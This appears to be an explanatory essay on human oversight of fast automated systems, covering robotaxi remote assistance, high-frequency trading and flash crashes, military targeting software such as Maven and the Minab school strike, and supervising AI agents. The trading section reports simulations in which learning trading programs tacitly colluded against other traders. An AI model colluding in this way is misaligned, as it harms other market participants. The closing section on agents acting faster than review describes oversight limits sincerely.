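*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and no federal limit on them. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to restrict remote driving, but the delay matters less for advice, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. The person giving the advice takes longer to look and think than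 the signal takes to travel, and moving the centre from Manila to Michigan wouldn't shorten that time.

A few companies let remote staff move a car, but only slowly. Tesla, which has run driverless taxis in Austin since June 2025, allows it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, remote staff can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). At that speed, a car covers about 9 metres in two seconds. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 staff had used it only in training. These speed limits give remote staff more time to intervene.

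Advice can also be wrong when it arrives in time. An NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection was to blame, but offers no evidence that it was. The incident is evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars ignore unsafe advice, and a car that asks for help because it doesn't understand a scene is poorly placed to judge the advice it gets.

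The companies object to the phrase "remote drivers", but critics insist on it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that all robotaxis have them, but that it matters more whether the car and the remote worker are safe enough together. That is the better question, and crash records help answer it. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A car can evidently be fairly safe without a person who could step in within a second. It is harder to tell how much the remote staff contribute, because all seven companies refused to say how often those staff help. Waymo argues that the number of requests for help means little, since the cars resolve most of them alone. But it also withheld the share of requests in which human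 advice changed the car's plan, which would have settled the point.

Waymo's recent trouble has had more to do with unusual situations than with slow reactions. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in 15 US cities meeting situations they had no script for. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that California banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways in November after several incidents, and that Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere too, calling the restriction temporary. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, in which officers hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it and human drivers have plenty of time to see what is happening.

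Remote advice is hardest to use on such roads. On a city street, a car that needs advice can often stop and wait. At 105 kilometres an hour, it travels about 146 metres during a five-second wait for an answer, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. Waymo then recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where police direct traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy was a software update, so the cars could stay in service.

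## Trading faster than people can follow

A driverless taxi can often stop while it waits for advice, but a trading program that waits loses the trade to a faster program. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell automatically, and much of their profit depends on reacting before their rivals. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Today almost all trading in the big markets is electronic, and the fastest firms measure their delays in millionths or billionths of a second.

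### How a race works

Suppose a dealer on an exchange in New Jersey offers to sell shares of a fund for $100.00 each. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Futures on the same index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a later date, trade near Chicago. The futures price jumps, so the fund's shares are now worth $100.05 and the dealer's offer is out of date. Several firms send orders to buy at $100.00, while the dealer sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains 5 cents a share at the dealer's expense.

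The futures exchange's computers are in Aurora, Illinois, and those of Nasdaq are in Carteret, New Jersey, about 1,180 kilometres away. In a straight line, the news would take

by microwave through the air: 1,180 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 3.9 milliseconds,

by optical fibre: 1,180 km ÷ 200,000 km per second ≈ 5.9 milliseconds.

A firm with a chain of microwave towers would beat one that relied on fibre by 2 milliseconds, a huge margin in high-speed trading. Firms also rent space next to the exchanges' computers and build their trading rules into hardware, which is faster than software.

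Economists call this kind of trading latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim set out the theory in 2015, pointing out that someone profits even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, because the exchange has to put one message first. They consider the spending on speed wasteful. Dealers who expect to lose some races also protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs other investors money.

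### Counting races in London

Until recently nobody knew how common these races were, because exchanges publish the orders that succeed but not the ones that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that includes the failed orders. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. The exchange had recorded when each message reached the edge of its network, the point after which the sender can no longer speed it up.

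The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. A typical share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A simple human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's, because the timing of the exchange's own computers was too erratic to keep the messages in order.

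Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner would have lost money at the price one second later. Races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of what they trade outside races, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that getting rid of races would cut the market's cost of trading by 17 per cent.

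The study's worldwide figure of $5 billion a year is much less certain. It is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one country, and the estimates run from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The study does show that the races are real and frequent, and that a household saving for retirement would hardly notice the cost.

### Six minutes in May 2010

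On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, without any news that could explain it. The market was already nervous about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500. The main events, in New York time, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
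| 2:41 to 2:42 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low, about 5 per cent down in under four minutes, and the exchange pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini starts to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
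| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |

The two regulators that investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), put much of the blame on the selling program. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to CNNMoney's summary of their findings, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), high-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first, but the program sold more when trading volume rose. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass contracts back and forth so quickly that volume rises to 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

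Accenture's price of one cent came from "stub quotes", placeholder orders far from any realistic price, which dealers posted when they had to quote something but didn't want to trade. Once the other buyers withdrew, these were the only buy orders left. A person would have seen at once that the price was absurd, but the programs carried out the trades because there was a buyer for each seller.

### Months to explain it

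The regulators' preliminary report came out twelve days after the crash and the main one on 30 September, according to the list in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices had fallen steeply for about four and a half minutes, and the main report took 147 days:

147 days × 1,440 minutes per day ÷ 4.5 minutes ≈ 47,000.

Each minute of the fall took about a month to explain. Much of that time was spent collecting and matching records, which a slow crash would also have required. The explanation didn't end the argument. Almost six years later, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) was still analysing the orders millisecond by millisecond.

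The fund company, Waddell & Reed, denied from the start that it had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that it was one of 250 firms trading the E-mini as it fell, and that the price had risen during its trade. Its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. The data company Nanex supported Waddell & Reed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports Nanex's finding that the program sold mostly after the market had hit bottom, and only to buyers already willing to pay its price. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes that delayed the data traders relied on.

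In 2015 US prosecutors charged another suspect in the crash, a London futures trader named Navinder Sarao. They accused him of "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of trading, to make others think that many people want to sell. He later pleaded guilty, but that doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. His fake orders were well away from the current price, and Aldrich and colleagues found that orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

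High-frequency traders probably didn't start the crash either. On the LSE Business Review blog, Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and three co-authors explain that these firms didn't build up large holdings while others were selling. A traditional dealer makes money by buying from people in a hurry to sell, then selling to others later. The fast firms instead tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell. This makes sense for each firm, but it means that a market that seems to have plenty of willing buyers can lack them when someone urgently needs to sell.

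Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that the public record of trades in a large S&P 500 fund fell further behind as prices dropped. At first nothing marked these trades as late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and the recovery started right afterwards. The researchers don't claim to know whether the delay helped cause the crash or was merely a by-product of heavy trading. But the delay was far longer than human reaction time, and anyone relying on that feed at the worst moment would have seen prices from before much of the fall.

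### A machine world below one second?

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; revised version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for events that, unlike the 2010 crash, were too fast for people to watch. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day.

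Their main claim is that these events change in character when they are shorter than human reaction time. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and his co-authors concluded that machines alone set prices below these durations, and that people join them in setting prices above.

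They explain the change with a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last *m* price movements. There are 2^(m+1) different strategies, and what matters is the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N.

With 100 traders and *m* = 9, there are 1,024 strategies, or about 10 per trader (η ≈ 10), so few traders do the same thing at once. Very fast programs have to be simple, which means a small *m*. With *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies and η is 0.16, so many traders use the same one and move the price together. Quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the price swings in this crowded case, but only about doubles them in the uncrowded one.

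The model plausibly explains how simple programs could all rush to trade the same way, but the evidence that they did is weak. The price data didn't identify the traders, so Johnson and colleagues couldn't check whether people were absent from the short events. The match with the grandmaster's reaction time is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reaction times vary so much between tasks that a break at many other durations would also have matched a human reaction time.

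Golub and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four very volatile months and traced about 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally forbid an exchange to carry out a trade when another exchange displays a better price, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who sends a sweep order takes responsibility for filling the best-priced orders on other exchanges, and can then work down through the orders on one exchange without stopping.

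Suppose exchanges A and B both have buyers at $50.00. The next buyers on A offer $49.80, $49.60 and $49.40, while the next buyer on B offers $49.90 for 1,000 shares. A seller who sweeps must first sell to the $50.00 buyers on both exchanges, but may then keep selling on A down to $49.40. The price on A falls by 1.2 per cent in a few milliseconds, while the buyer on B is still offering $49.90. In October 2008, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, of which the last 57 were sweeps.

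Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule was an unlikely cause, because spikes were as common as crashes. This is evidence against a rule that restricts only selling, but not against Golub's explanation, because buyers can sweep as well as sellers. Golub's explanation is still incomplete, because it leaves more than a quarter of the events unclassified and doesn't account for why there were so few buyers on one exchange.

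Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, suggest an answer to the last question. They applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events occurred on one day, during a rush to buy heavily shorted shares. The largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Most events came shortly after the main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders. They conclude that a thin market is the main cause, whoever is trading. Their data don't identify traders either, so the claim that it doesn't matter who is trading rests on similar patterns in years when machines did different proportions of the trading.

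Studies of particular kinds of firm have mixed results. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off extreme price shocks, but found that they made the shocks worse by trading in the same direction. In Britain, a research note by the financial regulator, the FCA, found that the firms driving such moves mostly trade on behalf of clients, though some use technology similar to that of high-frequency traders. An "all-machine phase" below human reaction time therefore seems doubtful, although nobody can step in during an event that lasts half a second.

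### Pausing the market

The oldest remedy is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. During one such halt, the five-second pause in 2010, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any out (IFM, 2011). A person can notice that something is wrong in that time but needs much longer to find out what. A pause can still help by giving buyers time to place orders before the next sale pushes the price down again.

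The best evidence that the pause helped is that futures prices recovered as soon as it ended. But the late trades received their labels at almost the same time, and Aldrich and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. The pause may also have been necessary for the data to catch up. With one crash and two possible causes of the recovery, the case for the pause is suggestive at most. The pause also covered only the futures. More than three minutes after the E-mini resumed trading, Accenture shares fell to one cent, so halting one market doesn't necessarily calm the others.

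After the crash, US exchanges proposed to pause trading in a single share if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as Compliance Week reported. The rule would have paused trading in Accenture, but a typical event on Johnson's list is too small to trigger it and is over within 1.5 seconds.

### Delaying orders

IEX, a US exchange that opened as an alternative to the faster ones, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, mainly by sending it through about 60 kilometres of coiled optical fibre. This doesn't change which firm's order arrives first, but it gives IEX time to adjust orders already on the exchange, which it does without the delay. Many investors there place orders whose price follows the best price on other exchanges. When that price changes, IEX adjusts these orders while a fast firm's attempt to trade at the old price is still travelling through the coil.

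The delay is at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London but less than a five-hundredth of a human reaction time, so it gives a slower program time to finish without giving people time to think. It does little for an ordinary order at a fixed price, since the owner's message to cancel goes through the same coil. The design therefore addresses one kind of race well, but it can't show what would happen if a whole market slowed down. Several other exchanges have proposed delays, and Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have not broadly agreed on which rules are appropriate.

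### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change. The exchange would collect orders for a short fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treat them as if they had arrived together, instead of handling them one by one. It would then find the single price at which the most shares could change hands. If the dealer in New Jersey and five fast firms learned of the Chicago price early in the interval, the dealer could cancel in time. If the dealer was too slow, the five firms would have to outbid one another, and most of the 5 cents would go to the dealer.

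Speed would still help when news arrived at the very end of an interval. For a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals, the chance of that is

10 microseconds ÷ 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 10,000.

Under batch trading, a faster connection would hardly be worth building. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that designs of this kind would save 17 per cent, but that figure is an estimate of what the races now cost, not a measurement from a market that switched. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, which shows that batch trading works in practice. It changed to continuous trading during the pandemic crash, so before-and-after comparisons are difficult.

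The main obstacle may be commercial. An exchange that switches alone risks losing customers who want to trade immediately, and the firms that trade fastest today have good reason to oppose the change.

### Clocks good enough to judge a race

This research requires accurate time-stamps. The US share-price records that Henrichs's group used for 2007 and 2008 were precise only to the second. Their data for 2014 are precise to the millisecond, and those for 2021 to the nanosecond. Only the 2021 data are precise enough to show a race decided by 10 microseconds.

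Precision alone isn't enough if the stamps come from different clocks. Aquilina and colleagues could rank messages because a single clock had stamped them all, so any drift affected both sides of a race equally. Comparing two firms' own records is harder. EU rules in force since 2018 require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time and to record events to the microsecond. If one firm's clock is 100 microseconds fast and another's is 100 slow, both are legal, but they disagree by

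200 microseconds ÷ 10 microseconds = 20 winning margins.

After the 2010 crash, the SEC required a central record of all US trading orders. Brokers who report to it are allowed clock errors of up to 50 milliseconds. Their clocks are accurate enough to reconstruct much of a crash lasting minutes, but too imprecise to show which of two racing firms acted first. Rules of this kind let regulators use instruments to observe trading they can't follow directly, and the permitted error determines which events they can put in order.

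### What traders know about their machines

In *Chronotechnics of the Present, Time-Critical Media Processes*, Ernst writes of the "time-beasts" of high-frequency trading. He thinks that the trading's fluctuations undermine the notion of a present moment, and that it hides things in time. He compares it to experiments in the 1960s that inserted Coca-Cola advertisements into television films too briefly for viewers to notice.

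The comparison is misleading because a hidden advertisement is meant to influence the person who fails to notice it, whereas a sniped order costs the dealer money whether or not anyone notices. As with online advertising auctions, the owner's control of the records hid the races from researchers more than their speed did. Ernst is more convincing when he writes that a program has no present until it produces a result, unless someone stops it to look. A trader can stop a program to examine it when running it on yesterday's data, but stopping it in the market means missing the trade.

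For *Trading at the Speed of Light*, his 2021 history of the speed race, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who design and run these systems. They could explain the main signals their programs used, such as a move in the futures price, a change in the balance between buy and sell orders, or a different price for the same share on another exchange. A person can state and check rules based on these signals at leisure. But firms keep their programs secret, so a trader can't know what everyone else's programs will do at the same moment. This secrecy is also why investigators of the 2010 crash couldn't simply run it again.

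Traders also know their programs statistically. The head of Virtu, a large high-frequency trading firm, once indicated that only about 51 to 52 per cent of its trades made money. A firm that makes 10,000 trades a day, wins 51.5 per cent of them, and gains as much on a win as it loses on a loss would expect 5,150 wins a day. If the trades are independent, the standard deviation is about 50, and the firm would have a losing day only about once in 700. Its owners could be confident of making money over a month without knowing whether the next trade would be profitable. But the trades may not be independent in a crash, when many lose money together for the same reason.

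### AI in the market

Large language models take a millisecond or more to produce each token, which is far too slow for races to trade first. A firm can use a model to read company news, where a delay of a few seconds may be acceptable, or to write and test its high-speed trading programs.

Programs that learn their own strategies raise a different worry. In 2025 the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji published simulations in which several trading programs learned by trial and error how to profit from private information. The programs came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits at other traders' expense. They never communicated, and nobody had told them to cooperate. It is not known whether this happens in real markets, which have many more participants and constantly changing conditions. But it would be hard to detect with the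 tools that regulators built for fast trading, because precise time-stamps show who acted first, while the suspicious behaviour here is trading less aggressively.

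## Weapons and the time left for judgement

In *Speed and Politics* (1977), the French theorist Paul Virilio argued that military power depends on speed, and that faster weapons leave governments less and less time to decide, until machines decide for them, much as they now do in the fastest trading. His main example is nuclear war. He put the superpowers' warning time in 1962 at 15 minutes, and wrote that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut it to 30 seconds for the Americans. By 1972, the warning time for ballistic missiles was about ten minutes. He read the arms treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed that year mainly as an attempt to keep human leaders in charge. He expected computer programs to take over the decision to fight if warning time fell below a minute.

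### Warning time, automation and deliberation

How much warning time a government has is a question of fact, and Virilio's figures are shaky. Washington is about 1,800 kilometres from Cuba. At an average of 3 kilometres a second, a missile would have needed

1,800 km ÷ 3 km per second = 600 seconds,

or ten minutes. The warning could have been much shorter, because American early-warning radars faced north, but better radar could fix that. Nor has warning time kept falling as he expected. An intercontinental missile still takes about half an hour, as it did in the 1960s, because its flight time depends mostly on distance and gravity. Warning times fell mainly because governments moved missiles closer, for instance on submarines.

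Virilio's prediction that machines would take over the response has come true only for some weapons. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down missiles without an operator's command. No government is known to have given a computer sole control over launching nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of that decision.

The loss of deliberation is harder to test, since it depends partly on how much thought such a decision deserves. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that the United States was unlikely to start a war with so few. He was right, so a few minutes can be enough for good judgement. But he later said he was only about 50 per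 cent sure, and nobody had time to consult a parliament or an ally.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Virilio's argument fits conventional missile defence better. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. An operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

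On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic signal asking the plane to identify itself, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

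The board found several causes besides the short time. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct access to the wider air traffic picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had almost no evidence except what the software displayed.

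Days later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at a Patriot radar and damaged it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes how a false missile track led officers to order the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired, although on his account the person who gave the order had not decided to shoot at anything.

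The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in a report of 2005. It judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles, but criticised a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. The result would be

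41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4 false alarms,

against nine real attacks, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that fired at every alarm would then shoot down four of its own side's planes. The Board recommended more operator involvement, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, similarly found that crews needed real expertise to supervise the system, and that routine drills didn't provide it.

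### One target every 86 seconds

A person choosing targets for an air campaign usually has far more time to decide than a Patriot crew. A building doesn't move, so an officer can spend hours checking it if there are few other targets. The time for each target shrinks when the number of targets grows faster than the staff.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the company Palantir, brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence together in one program, where officers can also plan strikes. It can suggest targets and weapons. Anthropic's Claude summarises documents for it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.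 The average pace was

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target.

This figure is a throughput, and says little about how long anyone spent on a target. If 100 teams had worked in parallel throughout the day, each could have given every target

100 × 86 seconds = 8,600 seconds,

or about 2.4 hours. With ten teams, it would have been 14 minutes. Much of the work also came earlier. Former officials told Albergotti that the military had built its list of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers examined it, and that reviewers would normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. These officials described the usual procedure, so their account doesn't establish how carefully anyone checked a particular building.

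The totals aren't always comparable either, because one target can be struck several times. An Israeli official quoted in March by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 6,000 Israeli strikes on 3,400 targets.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. That is plausible, but the average pace doesn't prove it. Better evidence would be the number of reviewers, the time each spent and the share of proposed targets they rejected.

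By July, according to sources O'Connor cites, the American commander had reported that the target list was mostly exhausted. This could make review harder, since targets found during a war haven't been studied for years beforehand. Feldstein also thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, which is a problem for Virilio's idea that speed brings power.

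### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

Press reports citing officials attribute the strike to several failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation. American databases still listed the site as military, although by 2017 a wall apparently separated the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't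 connected to the main database.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90 per cent. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team shrank from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Maven condensed hours of preparing and checking targets into minutes. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting software did contain repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency".

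Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Erfan, the company later enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. The addition suggests that the missing check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

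The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault by mid-March, and investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

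Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike, and he argued that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, could have prevented it. The later reports mostly agree with him about the source of the mistake, since the database was wrong long before the war. They add that people relied on a fast system to catch mistakes that it missed. Headlines saying that the Pentagon blamed AI therefore give too much weight to one cause.

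Speed can't explain why a correction from 2019 was still missing in 2026. It may explain why nobody noticed in the last days, but the work required was modest. Ten minutes of searching maps and websites for each of 1,000 targets would take

1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes,

or about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Some targeting experts want to automate such searches and send anything odd to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The search wouldn't find every hidden school, but this one appeared in Iranian business listings.

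### When speed saves lives

The case for automatic weapons is strongest when an attack leaves no time for a person to act. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds. A missile three times as fast arrives in 28. If several come at once, a crew that has to approve each shot may run out of time to stop them all.

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the risks of failing to fire and of firing by mistake. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a gun that could fire at missiles automatically, but it was on standby. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed staff. Keeping a person in charge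 didn't prevent the *Vincennes* error, and the *Stark*'s automatic gun might have saved lives if the crew had switched it on.

Fast targeting can also protect crews. If approval takes 40 minutes, a pilot may have to circle within range of enemy missiles, and a mobile launcher may drive away before the strike. A fast opening attack can destroy weapons before the other side uses them. But these are reasons to strike quickly, and staff can check a fixed building before the first aircraft takes off. Unlike the *Stark*'s deadline, which came from the speed of the missiles, the deadline for reviewing the Minab target came from the war plan.

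Supporters of required human judgement cite the law of war, under which an attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A computer can estimate how many people are in a building, but weighing their lives against the value of a radar station is a moral and legal judgement that someone should answer for. The main counterargument is that people also judge badly under pressure. This is a good reason to have software check human decisions, but a weaker reason to remove the person when there is time to think.

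### What US policy and the UN drafts require

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which covers cases like the *Stark*.

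Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of experts received a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures such as limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation.

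The United States has long preferred the word "judgement" to "control", and the difference matters for fast weapons. Officers exercise judgement when they decide, weeks beforehand, that a ship's gun may fire at anything approaching above a certain speed. "Control" implies that somebody can still affect what happens during the attack, which may be impossible in 28 seconds. Limits on where and for how long the gun operates are a sensible compromise, because people can set them in advance and they still apply when nobody has time to react.

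It isn't clear that either text would have changed much at Minab. Both concentrate on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, while Maven helps people who still approve the strikes. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve in a day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm. A rule that blocked any strike based on old images until someone had looked at new ones would be such a tool, and for a fixed building it would cause little delay. But if CNN's sources are right, the software already contained warnings of this kind, so the rule would help only if staff under pressure couldn't click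 past it.

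## Human oversight of AI agents that outpace review

An AI agent with ordinary office permissions can do harm by deleting files, sending emails or changing a customer database, often in steps that take a fraction of a second. Companies usually promise that a person will supervise the agent, as armies do with targeting software. They can keep that promise only if the person has enough time to intervene while the harm is still preventable.

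### Four steps before the harm is done

To prevent harm, an overseer has to notice that something is happening, understand what it means, decide what to do and then do it. All four steps have to fit into the interval of intervention. Here it runs from the first visible sign of an action to the last moment when someone can still stop or reverse the harm:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ interval of intervention.

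Suppose one agent is tidying a shared drive and writes a command that deletes 5,000 files. The command takes half a second to appear on the screen and half a second to run. Another agent finishes a 3,000-word report at 2 p.m., which a manager has to send to a client at 5 p.m. Plausible times for the person in charge are:

| | Deleting files | Drafting a report |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 seconds | 30 minutes |
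| Understanding | 10 seconds | 75 minutes |
| Deciding | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Acting | 1 second | 15 minutes |
| Total | 16 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Interval of intervention | 1 second | 180 minutes |

The person watching the drive is 15 seconds too late even without looking away, while the manager has 55 minutes to spare. Both agents may run on the same model at the same speed, but a deletion takes effect at once, whereas a draft does nothing until somebody sends it. If the drive kept deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, the interval would grow from a second to a month, and an owner who noticed a week later that a file was missing could still restore it.

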